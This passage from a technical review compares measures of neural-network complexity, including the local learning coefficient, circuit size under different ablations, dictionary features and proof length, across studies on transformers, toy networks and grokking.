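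Standard SGLD was unsuitable because it moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size and changed the model's predictions. When a pull toward the trained weights was made strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected little except the pull. Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the samples to a region where predictions stay nearly the same. In that region the loss was almost perfectly quadratic, and the corrections beyond curvature were tiny (0.03% of the estimate in a typical case). The estimate never settled as nβ increased, because the curvatures range from large to small without a gap and raising nβ kept adding directions to the count.

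At the end of training, removing components with higher estimated LLCs tended to do more damage, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where the circuit hadn't been identified, the correlation was only 0.16.

To follow changes during training, they used each component's total curvature instead of its LLC. Changes in total curvature correlated with changes in the effect of removing the component, with a median correlation of 0.51 after they controlled for loss, weight size and training step. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, because comparing a component's curvature with the median removal effect of all components gave almost the same value, 0.50.

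A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component. It followed changes in the removal effect for the 118 components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all for those inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues attribute this to circuit components becoming more important by acting more strongly along directions that were already constrained, which raises total curvature but not the count. The study covers one model and one artificial task, but it gives a reason to doubt that a component's LLC will show when a circuit grows stronger.

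### Measuring the volume itself

The LLC describes how the volume changes with the tolerance ε, not how large the volume is. The losses w² and 100w² both have an LLC of 1/2, but at any tolerance the first allows a range of w ten times as wide. At a practical tolerance, the LLC can also rank losses differently from their volumes. The loss 10,000w⁴ has an LLC of 1/4, so it counts as simpler than w², but at ε = 0.01 it allows a range of only 0.06, compared with 0.2 for w². Its range is wider than that of w² only when ε is below 0.0001.

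Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume at a fixed tolerance. They want to know how likely random initial weights are to land in the region around the trained weights where the network's predictions stay almost the same. They move outward from the trained weights in random directions and record how far they can go before the predictions change too much. In N dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of the Nth powers of these distances.

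With millions of dimensions, nearly all of that average comes from a few rare directions in which the network can move very far. A random sample misses them, so the plain estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often, using information that common training algorithms already collect. Their method needs far fewer samples than SGLD, but its volume estimate is usually still too small.

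The estimated probability for Pythia-31M is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or 1.2 billion bits. That is 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 normally used to store a number. Some of the excess may come from underestimating the volume, and some from trained weights that lie far from typical initial values. In the experiments, the number of bits rose during language-model training and was higher for networks that had overfitted their training data.

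### Weights with the same score

A regular minimum of a model with d parameters has an LLC of d/2 whatever function the network computes, so the LLC there contains no information about the features, their number or their arrangement. In a given model, the LLC varies only with degeneracy, which depends on the architecture, the data and the loss as well as on what the network has learned.

The LLC can also miss a change in the activations completely. Suppose a network fits its data exactly, and we add a hidden neuron whose outgoing weight is zero. Whether the neuron responds to dogs, the colour red or random patterns of pixels, its incoming weights don't affect the loss while its outgoing weight is zero. Under a squared-error loss, the neuron therefore adds at most 1/2 to the LLC, however many incoming weights it has. A thousand such neurons could encode a thousand more properties of the input,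 and the layer's effective dimensionality and feature count could rise steeply. The LLC would rise by at most 500, whether the neurons encoded a thousand different properties or all encoded the same one.

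## How large is the circuit behind a behaviour?

Circuit size counts only the parts of a network that a particular behaviour needs, so it excludes neurons whose outgoing weights are all zero. To measure it, researchers must decide what counts as a part, how to remove one, and how closely the remaining parts must reproduce the full network's behaviour.

### Nodes, edges and ablation

A circuit's nodes can be single neurons, whole attention heads or dictionary entries. One attention head contains many separate channels, so a computation that takes up one node in a coarse graph may take up dozens in a fine one.

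Removing a node or edge is called ablation. The network still needs some value in that place, so researchers substitute one. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the average over a dataset, and resample ablation uses the value from another, randomly chosen input. The circuit is whatever they leave intact. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define its faithfulness as

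(m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, and "empty" is the model with every part ablated. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1. The score can exceed 1 if the removed parts were getting in the way.

The toy network shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose we rotate the pentagon until the first feature's direction lies along the first neuron. The sum that reaches the ReLU at the first output is then, apart from the bias,

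x₁ + 0.31x₂ − 0.81x₃ − 0.81x₄ + 0.31x₅

Six connections produce it, five into the first neuron and one from that neuron to the output. We keep the outgoing connection and restore the incoming ones in the order x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂, x₅. For a simple faithfulness score, we divide the mean squared difference from the full network's sum by the variance of that sum and subtract the result from 1.

| Connections kept | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
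|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 37% |
| 3 | 66% | 66% |
| 4 | 92.4% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 96% | 96% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

With mean ablation, the circuit has four connections at a threshold of 90%, five at 95% and six at 99%. At a threshold of 92%, it has four with mean ablation and five with zero ablation. If only the first feature is ever on in the test inputs, two connections reproduce the sum exactly with zero ablation. Two connections also copy the first feature better than the full network does, because they leave out the interference. A researcher who scores circuits on accuracy, rather than on agreement with the full network, could therefore stop at two connections.

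### Training networks with few connections

In a dense transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to almost everything around it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also limited nonzero activations to about a quarter of those at each location.

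The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. One task was to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and another was to track whether a variable held a set or a string.

Their nodes are individual neurons, channels inside attention heads, and reads from or writes to the residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer adds to). An edge is one nonzero weight. To find a circuit, they give every node an on-off switch and train the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. Switching a node off fixes it at its mean activation over the training data. They look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which means a probability of about 86% on the right answer.

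A model's score is the geometric mean of its circuits' edge counts across the tasks. Two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 but an ordinary mean of 505, so one large circuit doesn't dominate the score. When the two models predicted code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. The ratio was similar at every target loss, so it doesn't depend on the choice of 0.15 as the target. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

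The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which type of mark closes the string. A researcher took about a day to interpret this circuit, including time spent deleting nodes that automatic pruning had missed. The task uses nine of the 41 edges that connect the circuit's main components to the rest of the network.

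Small circuit diagrams can omit many connections. A circuit that determines whether a model closes one bracket or two has 7 nodes and 4 edges in simplified form, but its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components omitted from the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues also removed some redundant parts and rescaled others to compensate, and they warn that this can hide superposition. Still, they used their account of the circuit to predict correctly that a very long list would cause mistakes, because the model averages its bracket signal over the preceding text and a long list dilutes it.

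Making the weights sparser at a fixed total size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions of code. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions. The wider model is more complex in one respect, because specifying which L₀ of its N weights are nonzero takes roughly L₀ log N bits, which grows with N. More training data improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

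Circuits with fewer edges can also have more complicated nodes. Gao and colleagues restricted every node in a circuit to two values, so that a reader would only need to know whether each node was on or off. The results were noisy, but the restriction generally harmed the sparser models more, even though their circuits were smaller.

The researchers couldn't keep the sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and these models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Barez and colleagues still list the size limit and the heavy computation as open problems.

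A more basic worry is that pruning may create a circuit instead of finding one. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) replicates the main results but shows that pruning can also reach a low loss on a nonsense task. Pruned circuits can lack attention patterns that matter in the full model, and can differ from it in the roles of their nodes and in how they generalise. The post therefore advises against judging circuits only by size and task performance. A related gap is that a weight explained on one task may do something else on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) addresses this gap, with encouraging results for weight-sparse models.

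### What to put in place of a removed part

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways that ablation can damage a network: deletion, which removes information the network needed, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. A spoofed value might make the input look like a different one or contradict what other components indicate. Only the damage from deletion shows how important the removed part was. In the toy network, zero ablation scores below mean ablation because zero signals that a feature is off, which is slightly wrong on average.

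Optimal ablation replaces a component with the constant that gives the lowest average loss on the task. The constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about any particular input. Li and Janson prove that no replacement that ignores the input can do better. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. For the sum in the toy network, with squared error as the loss, the best constant is the mean.

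The choice of ablation method matters much more in GPT-2 small. Li and Janson used a task in which the model must work out who receives something. If Mary and John go to a shop and Mary gives away an apple, the answer is John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. The best 1,000-edge circuit under optimal ablation had 62% less error than the best under mean ablation and 88% less than the best under resample ablation. Researchers can therefore get a much smaller circuit with the same error by changing only what they substitute for the rest of the model.

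Optimal ablation doesn't remove all spoofing, because every available constant may still convey information to the network. Researchers also fit the constants to the task, so the ablated parts may push the output towards answers that are common in that task.

Another popular method takes the replacement value from a matched prompt that differs only in the detail under study. This makes spoofing less likely, but it can hide part of the circuit. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the swap leaves the name intact and the components that copy it appear unnecessary. Gao and colleagues got better scores this way in early experiments but found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

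### Changing the prompts

Researchers usually collect prompts for a task, find one circuit and treat it as the way the model does the task. Rai and colleagues tested this assumption on GPT-2 small, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They made 32 versions of four tasks, varying the sentence structure, the complexity or the subject matter. For each version, they took the top 5% of the model's edges as the circuit and tested it on other versions of the same task.

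Both circuits worked on both versions in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs, one circuit transferred and the other didn't, and in seven pairs neither did. One task, which asks which object is in which box, accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the overall proportions mostly describe that task. In Qwen, the circuit for box questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Other failures may be small, because a transfer counted as failed whenever the shortfall exceeded the estimated noise.

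Rai and colleagues also mixed two tasks on purpose. In Llama, a circuit found for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit found for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture contained edges from both and did about as well as the specialised circuits or better, scoring 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. The experiment gave all three circuits the same number of edges, so a reader could not tell from size or faithfulness that one of them combined two mechanisms.

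They propose first sorting the prompts into groups that seem to rely on the same components, then looking for circuits. The groups largely separated the versions in the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. In the other pairs, the results weren't consistently clearer than those from random groups.

### A rotation that removes edges

A count of edges also depends on how a network's features line up with its neurons. At most angles of the pentagon, every feature in the toy network connects to both neurons and both neurons connect to every output, which makes 20 edges with nonzero weights. When the pentagon is rotated so that the first feature lies along the first neuron, two of those weights become zero, leaving 18 edges, but the network still computes the same function. The change is larger for a single behaviour, since reproducing the first output exactly takes 12 edges at most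 angles and six when the first feature lies along the first neuron.

The same problem affects comparisons between dense and sparse transformers. In a standard dense transformer, the residual stream's axes are largely arbitrary. Weight-sparse training acts on individual weights, so it favours features that line up with the axes. Some of the 16-fold difference in circuit size may therefore come from better alignment instead of simpler computation, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

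### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even with fixed axes and perfect faithfulness, a network can contain many circuits for the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on its own.

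They then tried to explain each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron. XOR has several such explanations. For example, a circuit could check that at least one input is on and rule out "both are on", or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid explanations in total, an average of about 536 each.

The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five. These are undercounts, because the search in this experiment skipped circuits that used more than 70% of the network. No network had exactly one explanation of this kind.

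Training on more tasks had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute between one and six gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose to four (p = 0.05), with no significant change after that. They had expected a fall because a network with more tasks should use its neurons more efficiently. A large language model performs many tasks but also has much spare capacity, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

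A behaviour can have many circuits and still have a single minimum circuit size, because circuits that tie for the smallest are all the same size. But having many circuits undermines the assumption that the smallest is the one the network uses. Méloux and colleagues see no reason to reject a quite different explanation only because it has one more node.

Finding the smallest circuit is also hard. The toy network's 20 connections have about a million possible subsets, and a network with 100 connections has about 10³⁰. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that circuit search is intractable in general. Nobody expects to find a method that gives the right answer for every network and stays fast enough to use as networks grow, though the search may still be easy for particular networks.

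Published sizes for large models are therefore upper bounds, and a better search can lower them. Li and Janson used matched-prompt ablation on GPT-2 small and found a circuit of 385 edges, 52% fewer than an older algorithm needed for a similar error. The search can also distort comparisons between models, because one that works better on sparse networks than on dense ones exaggerates the difference in their circuit sizes. Gao and colleagues reduced this risk by retuning their search for every model and task.

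### Edges between dictionary entries

Using dictionary entries as nodes removes the dependence on rotation, but in the toy network it also increases the number of edges. Suppose each feature has its own entry. The effect of an entry on an output is then the dot product of two pentagon directions, which is 1, 0.31 or −0.81. Since none of these is zero, there are 25 edges from entries to outputs at every angle, compared with only nine or ten from neurons to outputs.

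Attribution graphs apply this idea to one prompt at a time. Their nodes are the dictionary entries that fire on the prompt, and their edges are estimates of how much each entry contributes to later ones. If 65 entries fire per token in each of 12 layers, a 20-token prompt has 15,600 candidate nodes. The graph's final size depends on how many the researchers prune. Gao and colleagues criticise these graphs for not fully explaining why attention heads attend where they do, so even a large graph can leave out part of the computation.

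Circuits that cover a whole task can be much larger. According to Gao and colleagues, the circuits that Samuel Marks and colleagues built from sparse autoencoder features need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs less computation. It predicts each entry's activation as a weighted sum of earlier entries' activations and penalises the weights so that most become zero. Two layers with 32,768 entries each have over a billion possible edges, and the strength of the penalty determines how many remain. Because the method doesn't ablate anything, an edge shows that one entry helps predict another but doesn't show that it causes the other to activate.

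The count now depends on the dictionary, whose entries can change from one random seed to the next. In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, suppose a behaviour depends only on whether the input is blue. If the dictionary has one entry for each colour and one for each shape, the circuit needs one edge, from "blue". If it has an entry for each combination, the circuit needs three edges, one from each blue shape. An attribution graph for a single blue square would have one edge with either dictionary, because the entries for the other two blue shapes don't fire on it.

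## Do the measures agree with one another?

The five measures give five different numbers for the toy network:

| Measure | Value | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimensionality | 2 | Participation ratio of the activations |
| Effective features | 5 | Shares of total activation over a dataset |
| Description length of the activations | 6.35 bits per input | 8 bits per value, after a one-off 80 bits for the dictionary |
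| LLC | at most 7 | All fifteen parameters free to vary |
| Circuit size | 4 connections | First output only, 90% faithfulness, mean ablation, first feature along the first neuron |

These values count different things (directions, dictionary entries, bits, constrained weights and connections), so they can differ without contradicting each other. The measures agree if they rise and fall together, but in this network they don't have to. If each feature were on for 5% of inputs instead of 10%, the description length would fall to 3.43 bits and the other four values would stay the same.

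### Changes that leave the function alone

We can rescale a neuron, or rotate a layer that has no ReLU, and cancel the change in the next layer's weights. We can also add unused neurons whose outgoing weights are zero, or duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. In the last row of the table below, the network stays the same but we measure it on other inputs.

| Change | Effective dimensionality | Effective features | Description length | LLC | Circuit size |
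|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale a neuron | changes | changes | changes | same | same |
| Rotate the layer | same | same | same | same | changes |
| Add unused neurons | rises or falls | rises or falls | can rise | can rise | same |
| Duplicate a neuron | changes | barely changes | barely changes | can rise | rises |
| Use other inputs | changes | changes | changes | can change | changes |

The entries in the table hold for a participation ratio, a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained after each change, and a dictionary code with a fixed error tolerance. The toy network's encoder and decoder share weights, which rules out rescaling, so the examples use a copy with separate weights for each.

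Rescaling a neuron changes its share of the variance and therefore the participation ratio. Rotating the activations doesn't change the ratio, because the eigenvalues stay the same. An unused neuron can raise the ratio by adding a new direction, or lower it if its variance is much larger than the rest. Duplicating the toy network's first neuron doubles the variance along one direction, which lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.8. On inputs where only the first feature is on, the activations lie along a line and the ratio is 1.

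The number of effective features also depends on scale. When the first feature lies along one neuron and we multiply that neuron by ten, some features have larger codes than others. A dictionary that still finds all five directions then gives 4.5 effective features. Rotation has no effect, because a dictionary can rotate with the activations. Unused neurons can carry new features, or one very active neuron can take most of the total activation and lower the count. Duplicating the first neuron leaves the count at almost exactly 5, but the number of features per neuron falls from 2.5 to 1.65. The count is 1 on inputs with only the first feature.

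For description length, multiplying a neuron's value by ten adds about 3.3 bits to the code for that value, and a rotated dictionary gives the same code. Unused neurons add bits if they carry information that the rest of the layer lacks. A duplicate mostly lengthens the dictionary, from 80 bits to 120 in the toy network. With only the first feature in use, the code shrinks to 1.27 bits per input.

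Rescaling and rotation are smooth, invertible changes to the weights, so they can't alter the LLC. When we add neurons, we can keep the network at a minimum by defining the loss as the departure from its current outputs. An unused neuron then adds at most 1/2 to the LLC per outgoing weight, and a duplicate adds at most 1/2 per new weight. Even giving the toy network's decoder its own weights raises the upper bound on the LLC from 7 to 10.5, because the ten extra weights add only three directions of freedom.

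Rescaling a parameter can change the estimated LLC, though it doesn't change the LLC itself. The language-model settings gave an estimate of 0.08 for the loss w². Writing w as 10v turns the loss into 100v², and the same settings then give 0.48.

The choice of inputs can change the LLC itself, as it did when the toy network's fifth feature was always off, or only its estimate. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials on ranges of x from −0.5 to 0.5, −0.75 to 0.75 and −1 to 1. The estimates were below the theoretical value, and they were lower for narrower ranges. A likely cause is that high powers of small numbers are close to zero. At x = 0.5, the twentieth power is about one millionth, so its coefficient hardly affects the loss and the estimator doesn't detect it. Lakkapragada's explanation,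 that different polynomials can coincide on a restricted range, is less likely because two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval.

Rescaling and unused neurons don't change circuit size, because neither affects which connections the behaviour needs. Rotation can double it, from 6 connections to 12 when the circuit must reproduce the first output exactly. Duplicating the first neuron has the same effect, because each copy carries half the signal. Under zero ablation, two connections are enough on inputs that contain only the first feature.

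No measure in the table is unchanged by every transformation, and only the LLC is unchanged by both rescaling and rotation. Therefore, one measure can give the same value for two networks that compute the same function while another gives different values.

### Complexity during grokking

Grokking can be used to test whether the measures agree on trained networks, because a network that has memorised its data should be more complex than one that has learned the rule. Bereska and colleagues measured both effective features and the LLC while a small network with 48 hidden neurons learned addition modulo 53 from 40% of the possible pairs. Across 100 checkpoints from one run, the two measures had a correlation of 0.908. But the number of effective features dropped sharply when the network generalised, whereas the LLC rose early and then declined smoothly.

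A high correlation along one training run is weak evidence that two measures capture the same thing, because any two quantities that mostly fall during training will correlate. For example, a straight decline has a correlation of 0.85 with a line that is flat except for an abrupt drop 60% of the way through. The reported p-value (below 0.001) adds little evidence, because the run contains only one transition and its checkpoints aren't independent observations, since each continues from the one before it.

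Bereska and colleagues estimated the LLC by sampling with nβ = 2 and γ = 5, which gives 0.22 for the loss w² instead of the correct 1/2. A more convincing test would be to train many networks and check whether those with more effective features at the same stage also have higher LLCs.

Repeated runs matter here because networks don't always generalise. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on the same task with the same share of the data, and only 168 grokked. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, averaged the LLC over 100 random seeds, again for addition modulo 53. Their network had 1,024 hidden neurons that square their inputs. After the network memorised the training data, the LLC climbed to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs rose.

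Cullen and colleagues also tracked the total curvature of the loss. Curvature and the LLC rose and fell together until the network had generalised. After that, the LLC kept falling to a plateau while the curvature began to rise. Had they stopped measuring at generalisation, they would have found a strong correlation and missed the later divergence. They suggest that continued training removed some constrained directions and sharpened the rest.

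Cullen and colleagues' theory doesn't account for the fall in the LLC. For this network, their formulas give at most 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for a typical generalising one. The second figure is 99% of the value for a network with no degeneracy. The formula for memorisation treats the first layer as fixed, so it counts fewer weights. They also present the generalising value only as a reference that trained networks may fall below.

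Comparing the LLC across architectures is riskier still. In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, the final LLC grew in proportion to the width of the hidden layer, although every width eventually generalised. Lakkapragada mentions a test on sine-wave data in which a wide network meant to memorise counted as simpler than a compact model suited to the rule, because the wide network's greater degeneracy gave it a lower LLC.

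DeMoss and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in the description length of the weights. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113. They then simplified the weight matrices and rounded their entries as far as possible without changing the loss by more than 1, and compressed the result. The compressed size rose during memorisation and fell as the networks generalised. Networks trained without regularisation (a penalty or noise that discourages complicated weights) kept a high compressed size and never generalised.

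Whether description length agrees with the LLC can depend on how well the researcher removes noise from the weights. When DeMoss and colleagues compressed the weights without simplifying them first, the file size hardly changed during training, because random detail left over from the initial weights and from training took up most of the file. Rounding alone gave files about twice as large as the full method did, and in some networks it did not show the rise and fall.

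DeMoss and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the weight matrices, which fell when the regularised networks generalised. Some of these networks were trained with a penalty on effective rank, so the fall is partly a result of the penalty. The effective rank of the weights also doesn't directly measure the dimensionality of the activations.

No study seems to have computed three or more of the five measures on the same networks, although a limited search could have missed one. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, come closest. They trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 and followed three related quantities:

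- They swapped the activations of individual attention heads between inputs to see which heads affected the answer. After generalisation, these heads were concentrated in the early and late layers, and bypassing the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 hardly affected accuracy.
- They used principal component analysis (PCA) on the embeddings of the numbers, which went from a disordered cloud to a ring.
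- They rounded the weights to four levels and estimated the length of a program that could produce the resulting patterns. This estimate fell sharply.

These resemble circuit size, effective dimensionality and description length, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a circuit size at a stated level of faithfulness or a dimension for the activations. They use the LLC only in a separate, simplified model, where they replace it with half the number of nonzero weights. Their formula for description length in that model is proportional to the same number, so the LLC and description length agree by construction.

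### One picture, two networks

The two skull networks give identical outputs but have very different internal representations. Kumar and colleagues call the conventionally trained network's representation fractured, because separate pieces handle the same concept in different contexts, and entangled, because pieces that should be independent affect each other. In an entangled image generator, for example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the foliage behind the person.

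Kumar and colleagues judged the difference by eye, so it is a matter of inference which of the five measures would detect it.

Intrinsic dimension almost certainly wouldn't differ between the two networks. Their inputs are a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, which the coordinates determine, so every layer's activations form a surface of at most two dimensions in both networks. The participation ratio could differ, but it isn't clear in which direction. Fractured pieces would raise it if they vary independently, but not if they are near-copies that vary together.

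The fractured network would probably have a higher feature count if each piece had its own dictionary entry. Its weights would probably have a longer description length too, because a code can't reuse one description for several pieces that do the same job in slightly different ways. Both predictions assume that the SAE or the compression method finds the regularities that a person sees in the pictures.

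The LLC is harder to predict because redundant pieces can compensate for each other, which gives the weights more freedom, but they also add weights that have to be set correctly. When Kumar and colleagues varied individual weights, the evolved networks were much better at producing meaningful variations of the image. The LLC wouldn't capture this, because it measures how far the weights can move without changing the output, not what the changed outputs look like.

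Circuit size looks like the best candidate. A circuit for one regularity of the image, such as its left-right symmetry, should be small if a single part of the network handles it and large if many parts do. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues, from theory rather than experiment, that fractured representations are largely invisible on ordinary data and show up when one changes something inside the network. This supports looking for the difference by intervening.

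Even so, circuit size would miss entanglement, the overlap between circuits for different behaviours, because two circuits can each be small while sharing most of their parts. The comparison also needs care because Kumar and colleagues convert the evolved network into ordinary layers, replacing connections that skipped layers with chains of neurons that pass a value along unchanged. These chains add nodes and edges without adding computation.

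### Profiles across layers and models

Bereska and colleagues compared the number of effective features in each layer of Pythia-70M with published profiles of intrinsic dimension. The feature count rises to a peak in an early MLP, falls in the middle layers, then rises again before a final drop. The researchers see a parallel with the rise and fall in intrinsic dimension that Ansuini's team found in image classifiers.

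The two profiles resemble each other only loosely. They come from different kinds of network, and the classifiers' intrinsic dimension had no second rise. Bereska and colleagues also counted features separately in attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. MLPs had the most features and attention outputs the fewest, so a profile that mixes these components partly reflects their different roles. In larger Pythia models, intrinsic dimension also peaks before the later layers, but at a few tens of dimensions, compared with thousands of effective features at the peak in Pythia-70M. To test the parallel properly, researchers would have to compute both measures on the same activations.

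The two counts should be close when there is no superposition. Bereska and colleagues trained small transformers to reverse or sort short sequences, and also built some directly from programs. They compressed the activations into fewer and fewer neurons. The networks used about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. With fewer neurons than that, the feature count fell along with the number of neurons, and eventually the networks failed at the task. The features in these tasks are probably active too often to share neurons.

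Even two measures of dimensionality can have opposite relationships with accuracy. *IdEst* (2026) compared image models trained without labels and found that accuracy rose with effective rank (rank correlation 0.49) but fell with intrinsic dimension (−0.74). If both figures come from the same models, the rank correlation between the two measures is at most about 0.22. The paper suggests an explanation for the opposite trends, which is that good representations compress the data onto a surface with few dimensions but curve that surface through many directions.

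### How tightly are the measures linked?

Some measures share a formula. The participation ratio, the exponential of entropy and the plain count of nonzero shares belong to a family called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to small shares. For shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the three measures give 2.5, 3.4 and 5. Their values always come in this order when they are applied to the same shares, so the participation ratio can't exceed the entropy-based effective rank. But effective features are computed from shares of dictionary activation and effective rank from shares of variance, so the formula implies no relation between their values.

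The theorem for singular models links the LLC to description length, although it concerns the description of data, not activations. In linear networks, the LLC is also related to dimension. If a linear network maps 100 inputs to 100 outputs through a hidden layer of r neurons and uses all of them, its LLC is r(200 − r)/2. With r = 10, the hidden activations have at most ten dimensions and the LLC is 950. Lakkapragada's estimates closely matched the shape of this curve but were about 13% too low.

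Lakkapragada also found that the LLC rose almost linearly with the dimension of the data in nonlinear autoencoders (R² = 0.998). However, the width of each autoencoder's narrowest layer rose with the data's dimension, so each extra dimension added 256 weights. These added weights could explain much of the apparent link between the LLC and dimension. Repeating the experiment with a fixed architecture would separate the effect of the data's dimension from that of the added weights.

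The evidence that effective features and the LLC agree is one correlation from one run. The link between the LLC and the rounding of Pythia's weights also rests on correlation, because the measurements don't match the formula. The LLC and the compressed size of the weights both fall during grokking, but in different networks.

The gap between other pairs of measures can be arbitrarily large. If two neurons store m equally common features in evenly spaced directions, the participation ratio is 2 for every m ≥ 3, while the feature count can grow with m. The gap between intrinsic and linear dimension can also grow without limit. A closed curve with coordinates cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on, up to k frequencies, has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a participation ratio of 2k.

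Circuit size can grow without the activations spanning more dimensions. If we replace the toy network's first neuron with k copies that each carry 1/k of the signal, an exact circuit for the first output needs 6k connections, but the participation ratio never rises above 2. Similarly, the LLC can barely change while unused neurons change the activations completely.

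## Does a higher score mean that a network is harder to interpret?

The five measures can disagree about which of two networks is more complex. If one of them tracked interpretability difficulty, people who want to interpret networks would have a good reason to prefer it. Testing this requires a separate measurement of difficulty, and there are four main ways to make one:

- Give a person or an automated agent some information about a network, and count how often they correctly predict its output on new inputs.
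- Describe a single neuron or dictionary entry in words, and check how well the description predicts when it fires.
- Choose a level of faithfulness, and find the size of the smallest explanation that reaches it.
- Choose a guarantee about the network's behaviour, and count the computing steps needed to prove it.

If researchers measure difficulty by the size of an explanation, and the explanation is a circuit, then circuit size tracks difficulty by definition and a correlation between the two would be trivial. Gao and colleagues, for example, judged how interpretable their weight-sparse transformers were by counting the edges in the models' circuits. The same is true of description length when researchers measure an explanation in bits. A real test of either measure has to use predictions, scores for single features or proofs.

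### How long is the proof?

A computer can check a proof, so a proof can't rest on an explanation that merely sounds right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They devised 102 ways to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy.

The most basic proof consists of running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. It gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

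Shorter proofs rely on knowing how the networks work. Each network has one attention head, which gives every number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it and copies what it attends to. The largest number therefore dominates the output, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof using part of this account only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the least favourable order. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and still guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. A proof using more of the account takes about 2²¹ operations but guarantees only 70%.

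The guarantee drops because the account leaves out small effects in the weights. For example, attention depends slightly on a number's position, though removing this effect changed the average accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Unless a proof analyses such effects, its guarantee must allow for them combining in the most harmful way, and this worst case grows quickly as they pass through more components. A person can therefore understand a network well and still have no short proof of how accurate it is.

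Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seem to require more understanding of the network. They measured what a proof leaves unexplained by the dimension of the space of functions it must still consider, which was about 2³⁰ for the basic proof and 2¹⁴ for the one that guarantees 95.3%. (This has nothing to do with the dimensionality of activations.)

The length of a proof depends on both the network and how much the proof's author understands about it. To compare networks, we would need the shortest proof of the same guarantee for each, but a cleverer author might always find a shorter one. Gross and colleagues compared many proofs about similar networks, so their results don't show whether any of the five measures predicts proof length.

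### Guessing which cars a model will buy

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, used prediction to measure how hard a network is to interpret. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to follow hidden rules. In one scenario, the model reads a description of a car that gives ten attributes, such as brand, year and price, and answers yes or no to buying it.

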